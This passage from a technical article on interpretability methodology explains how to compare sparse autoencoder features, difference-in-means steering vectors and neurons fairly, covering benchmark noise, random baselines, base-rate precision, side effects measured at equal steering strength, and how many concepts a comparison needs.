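The last column is how far apart two single runs must be before a researcher can conclude, at the 95% level, that one SAE is better. If one run has standard deviation s, the difference between two runs has standard deviation s√2. With only five runs, the estimate of s is itself rough, so Chanin multiplies by 2.78 (from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom) instead of the usual 1.96:

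smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

For spurious correlation removal with 500 features, the smallest reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.022, or about 0.086, so two SAEs that scored 0.35 and 0.42 in single runs would be too close to rank. For targeted probe perturbation with 10 features, the standard deviation is 0.010, so the smallest reliable difference is about 0.039, which is larger than the average score of 0.025.

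This threshold accounts only for noise in the test, and retraining the SAE from another seed adds more. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, probing accuracy for the trained SAE had a standard deviation of 0.026 across three training runs, about three times the 0.009 in the table. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is about as large as the standard deviation across runs.

The second check used artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*, where Chanin could calculate how well each SAE's decoder directions matched the true features. The table gives the rank correlation, across SAEs, between this match and the test scores. Some tests covered rare features that the SAEs were too small to include, and a good test should show no correlation for those features.

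| Test | Features the SAE should have | Features it should lack |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, one feature | +0.70 | +0.01 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 features | −0.03 | +0.42 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 features | +0.60 | +0.71 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | +0.65 | not tested |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | −0.64 | not tested |

Targeted probe perturbation tracked quality better on the features that the SAEs lacked than on those they should have had. Spurious correlation removal worked with 10 features but ranked better SAEs lower with 500. Even with 10, it scored 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features. The correlation between scores and SAE quality also ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variations of the artificial data.

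The third check followed SAEs through training on Gemma 2 2B. With 500 features, scores on both tests fell during training. With 10 features, the spurious correlation removal score still fell for two of the four SAEs. Falling scores alone would be weak evidence against the tests, because training optimises reconstruction and sparsity and could make concepts less isolated. Together with the results on artificial data, they are a good reason to follow Chanin's advice and stop using both tests.

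Both tests do detect a broken SAE. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the features, both scores fell to about zero. Probing accuracy and label scores did not change, because they depend only on when a feature is active, not on its decoder direction, so a high score on either is not evidence that steering with the feature will work.

Karvonen and colleagues had counted both rejected tests among those on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. Those two results are now weak evidence for the design, but its low absorption rate and its lead on the artificial data do not depend on those tests.

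Most of the remaining tests can distinguish very different SAEs but not similar ones. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAE variants with three seeds each and found that only 7 of 34 measures reliably separated the variants. Four of the seven measure reconstruction. The other three are the combined RAVEL score and probing with one feature and with five features on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' study. On several other measures, a different variant scored best for each seed.

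### Random baselines for contrastive directions

A difference in means has no dictionary to freeze, so the baseline has to be another direction, which researchers call a null. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares three ways to make one. The simplest is a random direction, equally likely to point anywhere. A stricter one is a random direction within the eight dimensions along which activations vary most. The third keeps the researcher's own prompt pairs but flips the sign of each difference at random:

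v = (1/n) × Σ εᵢ δᵢ

where δᵢ is the difference for pair i and εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

Sign flipping randomizes only which member of each pair is treated as having the concept, but it can leave some of the concept in the null. If every pair difference is (2, 0, 0), any combination of signs gives a multiple of (2, 0, 0), which becomes the original direction or its reverse when scaled to the original length. The overlap is smaller when the pairs are noisy. In the earlier noise model, with a true difference of length 8 and 72 pairs, a sign-flipped direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.12 with the true one, compared with 0.02 for a random direction. *SteerCheck* measures how much alignment remains and notes that overlap alone does not prove that the null is invalid.

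A researcher can also shuffle the labels, randomly splitting the same texts into two groups and recalculating the difference in means. Another baseline is the difference between unrelated texts, which the forum study of activation plateaus used. According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure alone could produce an effect, whereas a random direction with the same covariance as real activations tests whether any typical direction would.

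*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared contrastive steering with several baselines at 109 settings. Steering shifted behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average. The average shift was near zero for random directions of the same length, for directions from shuffled labels, and for directions scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The last baseline is the most informative because directions of the same length can disrupt the model by different amounts.

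The number of random directions limits how strong the conclusion can be. *How Far Can You Steer?* used 20 for each null distribution, so its p-values cannot be lower than 1/21, or about 0.05. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) used 100. In one of its tests, on Llama 3.1 8B, the observed score was 0.601, while 95% of the random directions scored between −0.075 and 0.075. The p-value was 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 random directions.

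A single random direction is not enough as a baseline, because it can itself affect the outcome. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used one random direction, which lowered the outcome under study by 6.6 percentage points at a steering strength of 16. The trained directions still moved the outcome by 23.7 points one way and 17.8 the other, relative to that random direction.

None of these random baselines detects a confound. The flawed sentiment direction that also encodes exclamation marks would outperform all of them, because its effect is real and comes from the labels.

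### Random baselines for neurons

When a researcher searches a layer for the neuron that best detects a concept, the random baseline should account for the number of neurons searched. Even if none of the 14,336 MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B were related to the concept, the best one would on average separate texts with the concept from texts without it by almost 4 standard errors. A separation of 3.5 standard errors would therefore be impressive for a neuron chosen in advance, but unremarkable for the best neuron found by searching the layer.

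*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) shuffles the labels repeatedly, records the largest difference in average activation that any SAE feature reaches each time, and compares the real maximum (31.55) with these shuffled maxima. It uses raw differences because dividing by each feature's spread produced larger values for shuffled labels than for real ones. The same procedure works for neurons.

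Ablation tests are fairer when the baseline neurons are about as active on the test texts as the chosen neuron. The obvious baseline is a set of random neurons from the same layer, but most neurons are inactive on most text, so setting a random one to zero usually changes nothing and almost any chosen neuron would have a larger effect.

### Injected vectors as an answer key

Researchers can also test an interpretability tool on a real model by adding a known direction and checking whether the tool reports it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used this method to test a tool made of two language models. One describes an activation vector in words, the other rebuilds the vector from the description, and training rewards accurate rebuilding.

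Bazzani and Mossing made contrastive vectors for 58 concepts, each from 64 pairs of passages, and added them to the activations of Qwen3-8B at layer 12 while it processed ordinary web text. Another model judged whether the tool's description mentioned the concept. At the standard strength, the added vector was as long as a typical activation vector. If the two are roughly perpendicular, adding the vector rotates the activation by about 45 degrees, so the test measures whether a tool detects a very strong signal.

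The test may be circular because it uses a contrastive vector to define each concept. Bazzani and Mossing left out xylophones because the xylophone vector did not make Qwen talk about xylophones. This was sensible, since the expected answer would have been wrong, but it means the test includes only concepts for which contrastive vectors work. Confounds cause a similar problem. If the passages about a concept were also more formal than the others, a tool that reported formality would be reading the vector correctly but would get no credit.

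The risk is greatest if someone uses injected vectors to compare the three methods. A difference in means computed from the same pairs used to build the injected vector would recover it perfectly, and injecting SAE decoder directions would similarly favour SAEs.

Results on injected vectors may also not carry over to information that the model produces on its own. The tool's score on the injection test kept improving for most of its training, but its ability to reveal the method behind a maths answer or the period when a text was written improved early and then declined. Results also depend on which layers the tool reads. A version that read many layers, including layer 12, detected injected concepts better than one that read only layer 24, which Bazzani and Mossing say is unsurprising.

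They also used 20 versions of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. The right answer comes from the training, not from a contrastive vector, so the test does not favour any of the three methods by construction. But it covers only knowledge that someone deliberately put into the model.

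## What a comparison must measure to show that one method is more precise

The tests so far measure different properties, and many gave one method more data, more settings to try or an easier list of concepts than another. Suppose a researcher wants to compare the methods fairly on one concept, French text as opposed to English. The researcher can look for it as a difference in means, an SAE feature or an MLP neuron.

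### Stating the claim first

"The difference in means is more precise for French" could mean that it raises fewer false alarms, that steering with it changes less besides the language, that it needs fewer units, or that it comes out the same on new data. A researcher who chooses among these meanings after seeing the results can often find one that favours their preferred method. Chanin compared how different tests rank the same SAEs. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 for very different SAEs and 0.08 for similar ones, so which of the similar SAEs ranked highest depended largely on the test.

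Researchers should state the claim before the experiment and name the property, the concepts, the model and the exact version of each method. One such claim is that, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, steering with a difference in means causes fewer wrong answers than steering with the best single feature of a particular public SAE, whenever both methods produce the same share of French replies.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tested something close to this by steering Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards each of 32 languages, using 70 questions that native speakers checked in every language. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of replies in the target language and the replies' relevance to the question. For French, a difference in means scored 96.4 out of 100, a set of language-specific neurons 96.5, and a difference in means over SAE features 64.6.

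On French, the difference in means and the neurons tied. Across all 32 languages, the difference in means led by about 4 points on average, but its median lead was only 1.3. Seven languages account for over 90% of the total lead, and Danish alone, at 36 points, accounts for more than a quarter. A claim about French would therefore need different wording from a claim about languages in general. Neither would be a claim about single units, because the neuron method changes 1% to 5% of the neurons and the SAE method can change the whole dictionary. The benchmark also defines a neuron as any entry of a layer's hidden vector, so it is unclear whether these are MLP neurons.

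The type of concept matters too. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which one kind of steering vector was better at shifting a model's general behaviour and another was better at tasks that require an exact output.

### Giving each method the same resources

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 English sentences and their French translations. All three methods should use the same 600 pairs to find a direction or unit, the same 200 to choose settings, and the same 200 for the final test. The difference in means averages over the 600 pairs. For the SAE and the neurons, the researcher scores every feature or neuron on those pairs and keeps the best one. Picking the SAE feature by its automatic label instead would test the label as well as the feature. The SAE was also trained on hundreds of millions of unlabelled tokens, which matters if the claim is about total data and compute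 rather than labelled data alone.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 ways of controlling Gemma 2 models. They had one language model write both texts in every pair in answer to the same instruction, so a method could not succeed by recognising who wrote a text, as it could in Wu and colleagues' data. They also varied the number of training examples. With only a few examples, the difference in means kept a relatively large share of the effect it had with all 144, while several trained methods needed many more to come close to their full effect. A comparison at a single data size can therefore favour either kind of method, so researchers should repeat it at several sizes.

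It is fairer to choose each method's layer from the same list, using validation data, than to give every method the same layer. *CLaS-Bench* found that a difference in means worked well in early layers at low strength but needed five times that strength around layer 20. Yang and colleagues steered at layer 20 in both of their models because three of the trained methods already used it. That layer is late in Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and about halfway through Gemma 2 9B (42 layers). The difference in means might have done better at another layer, since it scored higher at layer 10 in Wu and colleagues' steering test on the smaller model.

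Each method must also be tested at the same number of settings. Suppose two methods are equally good at every setting, and each measured score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. On average, the best of 15 settings will look 0.05 better than it is and the best of 100 will look 0.075 better, so the method with 100 settings will score more than 0.02 higher. *CLaS-Bench* had public SAEs for only five of the model's 32 layers, so the SAE method had fewer chances to find a good setting or to score well by luck. Limiting the other methods to those five layers would show how much this matters.

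Fresh test data removes this bias. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the same prompts they used to compare the methods, and acknowledge that this may make the scores somewhat optimistic. Mueller and colleagues criticise the field for using improvised evaluations to compare new methods with old ones. Their benchmark has separate data for training, validation and public testing, plus a private test set that entrants never see. In a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public sets. For French, the equivalent would be to test on recipes and text messages if the training pairs came from news.

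Yang and colleagues found that the side effects of steering can grow on prompts unlike those used to choose its strength. They chose strengths on English prompts and then tested them on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the concept appeared about as strongly as in English for most methods, but steering reduced the relevance of the replies more than it had in English for 11 of 13 methods, and their fluency more for 9. For the difference in means, the loss of fluency more than doubled.

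Differences in conditions can also explain why studies disagree. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, examines studies that reached different conclusions about SAE features as classifier inputs. The studies differed in how they combined tokens, which features they kept, which classifier they trained and which baselines they used, so their results need not contradict each other. The survey recommends fixing the model, layer, data split, labels and tuning budget, then deliberately varying the other choices.

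### Measuring detection at a realistic base rate

As the earlier base-rate table showed, detecting a rare concept precisely requires a very low false-alarm rate. If French appears in 1 text in 1,000 and the detector finds 90% of the French texts, a precision of 90% requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% (1 in 10,000). The 200 English sentences in the final test set are far too few to measure a rate that low. Even if a detector raises no false alarms on n negative texts, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. With the 3,600 extra negatives that Wu and colleagues used for each concept, a perfect result would only show that the rate is below about 0.083%, so precision at this base rate could still be as low as 52%. Showing that precision is at least 90% would take about 30,000 negatives without a false alarm. Negatives are easy to collect, because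 almost any English text will do.

Hard negatives for French include English articles that quote French, restaurant menus, and texts in Spanish or Catalan. These are rarer than ordinary English text, so the researcher should measure the false-alarm rate for each kind separately and weight each rate by how common that kind is. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 0.005% of ordinary texts and 2% of English texts that quote French, and that the quoting texts make up 0.5% of all negatives. The overall false-alarm rate is 0.015%, and two thirds of the false alarms come from the quoting texts. Precision is 86%. Measured precision would have been about 95% if the test had left out the quoting texts, and about 8% if they had made up half the negatives.

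The researcher must also set the threshold on validation data, not on the test data.

### Comparing side effects at equal effect

Now suppose the researcher steers the model towards French and measures how much this raises the share of replies in French and the share of factual questions the model gets wrong. In this invented example, method A raises the French share by 0.40 and the share of wrong answers by 0.10, while method B raises them by 0.20 and 0.02. Method B looks more selective, with ten units of target effect per unit of side effect, compared with four for A. Barez and colleagues' selectivity score, the target effect divided by the sum of both effects, is also higher for B, at 0.91 compared with 0.80.

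But A was running at a higher strength. When the researcher turns it down until it also raises the French share by 0.20, its side effect falls to 0.01, half of B's, and its selectivity score becomes 0.95. The researcher could not have predicted this from the first measurement, because side effects often grow faster than the target effect. If the two were proportional, A's side effect would have fallen only to 0.05, and B would still be more precise. The researcher therefore has to measure each method at many strengths.

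| Rise in the share of French replies | Rise in wrong answers, A | Rise in wrong answers, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | not reached |

The full curves cross, so neither method is more selective at every effect size. B has the smaller side effect at an effect of 0.10, A has the smaller side effect between 0.20 and 0.30, and only A reaches 0.40.

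Steering strengths are not directly comparable across methods, since one unit of an SAE feature and one unit of a difference in means can change the activations by different amounts. Bhalla and colleagues therefore measured the size of each edit relative to the length of the original activation vector. Comparing methods by edit size can still mislead. One of their methods steers towards a word by pushing activations along the direction that the model uses to score that word. As the edits grew, its text lost coherence more sharply than the text from most other methods. But it needed only small edits to produce the intended word, so in two of their three models it had one of the best trade-offs between coherence and how often that word appeared.

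The result also depends on whether the researcher averages the curves across concepts before or after choosing a strength. Suppose a method works for one concept only at strength 1 and for another only at strength 3, with an effect of 0.4 each time. Averaging the two concepts at each strength gives a curve that never rises above 0.2, but choosing the best strength for each concept gives an average of 0.4. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) found this kind of difference in a test on seven emotions. A method based on principal components scored higher than a form of the difference in means when each emotion had its own best strength, but the averaged curve for the principal-components method was well below the other. Its best strength varied more between emotions, so it gained more from the separate choices.

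The right average depends on the use. Someone who can tune the strength for French should look at the score with a separate strength for each concept, while someone who needs one setting for hundreds of concepts should look at the averaged curve.

An area under the curve combines all the points into one number, but that number depends on how the horizontal axis is spaced. Mueller and colleagues use such an area to score circuits by how much of the model's behaviour they reproduce at each size. Because the axis is the share of the model's connections, circuits with less than 1% of the connections cover only 1% of the axis. A claim about compactness is mostly about these small circuits, so a researcher making one should also report the individual points.

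### Deciding which side effects to count

A method can look selective because nobody measured what else it changed. Researchers should choose in advance which other behaviours to test, including both unrelated behaviours and close neighbours of the target, just as detection tests need hard negatives. *CLaS-Bench* found that the steering directions for French, Spanish, Italian and other Romance languages are similar, so steering towards French might also produce Italian words.

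Yang and colleagues measured eleven side effects, including fluency, factual knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals of harmless requests. They expressed each as a share of its range and averaged them. In both Gemma models, any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt also had larger average side effects. Some steering methods had beaten prompting on AxBench's narrower score.

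Different side effects can produce the same average. A value of 0.09 could mean that all eleven measures got worse by 9% of their range, or that one failed completely and the others stayed the same. Improvements on some measures also cancel losses on others. If steering towards French made the model better at mathematics and equally worse at refusing dangerous requests, the average would be zero, although both changes are side effects. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering improved some unrelated measures and that reversing the direction removed or reversed the gains, so such cancellation can happen.

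To support a claim about selectivity, researchers should count both increases and decreases in the measures. Random variation then adds to the total instead of cancelling out, so they should also run the unsteered model a second time to see how much the measures change by chance.

### How many concepts are enough

A result for French is evidence about French. To claim that one method is more selective for concepts in general, the researcher has to repeat the comparison on many concepts, taken from a list that none of the methods produced. Each concept gives one paired difference, such as B's side effect minus A's at the same target effect. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the true average difference is 0.05, the number of concepts needed is

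n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 126

The 1.96 is how many standard errors from zero the average must be to be significant at the 5% level, and the 0.84 adds enough margin to give an 80% chance of passing that threshold. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of concepts needed. Detecting a difference of 0.10 takes 32 concepts, while detecting 0.02 takes 785. With the same standard deviation, 20 concepts can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.13, and 50 concepts a difference of about 0.08. Yang and colleagues used 500 concepts for their less demanding measures but 50 for the more demanding ones, where they could miss moderate differences.

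Testing more prompts for each concept helps less than testing more concepts. Suppose the standard deviation of 0.2 combines a real variation of 0.16 between concepts with a measurement noise of 0.12 from using only ten prompts for each (0.16² + 0.12² = 0.2²). With 100 prompts for each concept, the noise falls to 0.04, but the researcher still needs 85 concepts, compared with 126 at ten prompts each. Adding even more prompts can't reduce the number of concepts below 81. Using 100 prompts for each concept also requires 8,500 replies from each method at each strength, compared with 1,260 when using ten.

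The calculation assumes that the concepts are independent, but the 32 languages are not, because related languages tend to give similar results. If the languages fell into eight families of four, with a correlation of 0.5 between the results within each family, they would count as only 32 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5) ≈ 13 independent concepts.

The researcher should also repeat the procedure with fresh prompts for the difference in means and a new training seed for the SAE. Yang and colleagues vary the prompts by drawing five training sets of the same size, and measure how much each method's improvement changes. This matters because one method's lead could be smaller than the noise in the test, as Chanin found for some SAE benchmarks.

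### Choosing baselines

Comparing a method with random directions and shuffled labels shows whether it does better than chance. Whether it is worth using depends on how it compares with simple alternatives, and the relevant alternative depends on the claim.

The simplest baseline for detecting a concept is to count words. This works unusually well for French, which words such as "et" and "les" identify almost perfectly. If all three methods detect French with 99% precision, we therefore learn little about the model. Detection tests are more informative for concepts that word counts miss, such as whether a French text is sarcastic.

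Steering is usually compared with prompting, so the quality of the prompt matters. Yang and colleagues tested a fixed instruction and a prompt that a language model wrote for each concept, using 50 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. Replies to the fixed instruction expressed the concept less strongly than replies to the model-written prompts, and their relevance fell nearly three times as much. In *CLaS-Bench*, the difference in means beat prompting by about 17 points, but the prompts were one-line additions such as "Respond in German". When the target was English, the model mostly ignored them and scored 7 out of 100. This is good evidence that steering can work where a short instruction fails, but not that it would beat a carefully written prompt.

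A researcher who wants to know what a direction represents does not need a method that beats prompting, since a prompt does not identify any direction. Prompting is still a useful reference because it shows how coherent the model's text can be while expressing the concept, and Bhalla and colleagues use it this way.

Researchers need to put as much effort into baselines as into the methods under test. Otherwise, an apparent advantage may disappear against a stronger baseline, as it did for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that even classifiers built on a model's true features might be only slightly better than ordinary ones, so failing to beat a linear probe does not show that a method's features are wrong.

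### Finding unknown concepts

So far the researcher has known from the start that the concept was French. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the well-known negative results on SAEs all come from tasks like this, where the method has to detect or steer towards a concept named in advance. They think SAEs are more useful for discovering an unknown concept. If a researcher doesn't know how two collections of documents differ, a difference in means can tell them apart, but it gives only a single unnamed direction. An SAE gives a list of labelled features, and "French text" might be near the top.

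Their main example is a study of news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on vector representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted how many readers a headline attracted, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including topic models and asking a language model directly, and raters found them more helpful.

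An unreliable SAE feature does less harm when a researcher uses it to form a hypothesis than when it serves as a detector. Someone can mark which headlines contain the concept and test the hypothesis without the SAE. That test can still give the right answer if the feature missed half of the relevant headlines, but a detector built on the feature would miss them every time it ran.

Discovery therefore needs its own measure of precision, the share of proposed concepts that hold up on new data. New data is essential because a search through thousands of features turns up some matches by chance, just as it does when the concept is known. The researcher should pick a short list of concepts, label them directly in fresh documents, and test only those. Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the real differences between the collections. One option is to add known differences,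 such as French documents in one collection, and count how many the method finds.

Peng and colleagues accept that other researchers may consider control of known concepts more important, and that SAEs may still do well at it. Their argument also doesn't show that SAEs are better than neurons at discovery, since neurons can be labelled and listed too. Showing that would require a direct comparison using the same number of proposed concepts from each method.

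### Claims and the measurements they need

| Claim about French | Measurements it requires |
|---|---|
| The method detects it more precisely | Precision and recall at the expected base rate, with hard negatives, a threshold set in advance and a word-count baseline |
| The method changes it more selectively | Target effect and a fixed list of side effects at many strengths, compared at equal target effect, with random directions as a control |
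| The method represents it more compactly | The effect reached with each number of units, counted in the same way for every method |
| The method gives more repeatable results | Results from new prompts and, for SAEs, new training seeds |
| The model uses what the method found | Ablation or interchange tests with the expected answer stated beforehand |
| The same holds for other concepts | Paired differences on enough independent concepts, about 126 in the example above |
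| The same holds for other models | The whole comparison again in models from other families |
| The method can find it without being told | The share of proposed concepts that hold up on new data, and the share of planted concepts that the method finds |
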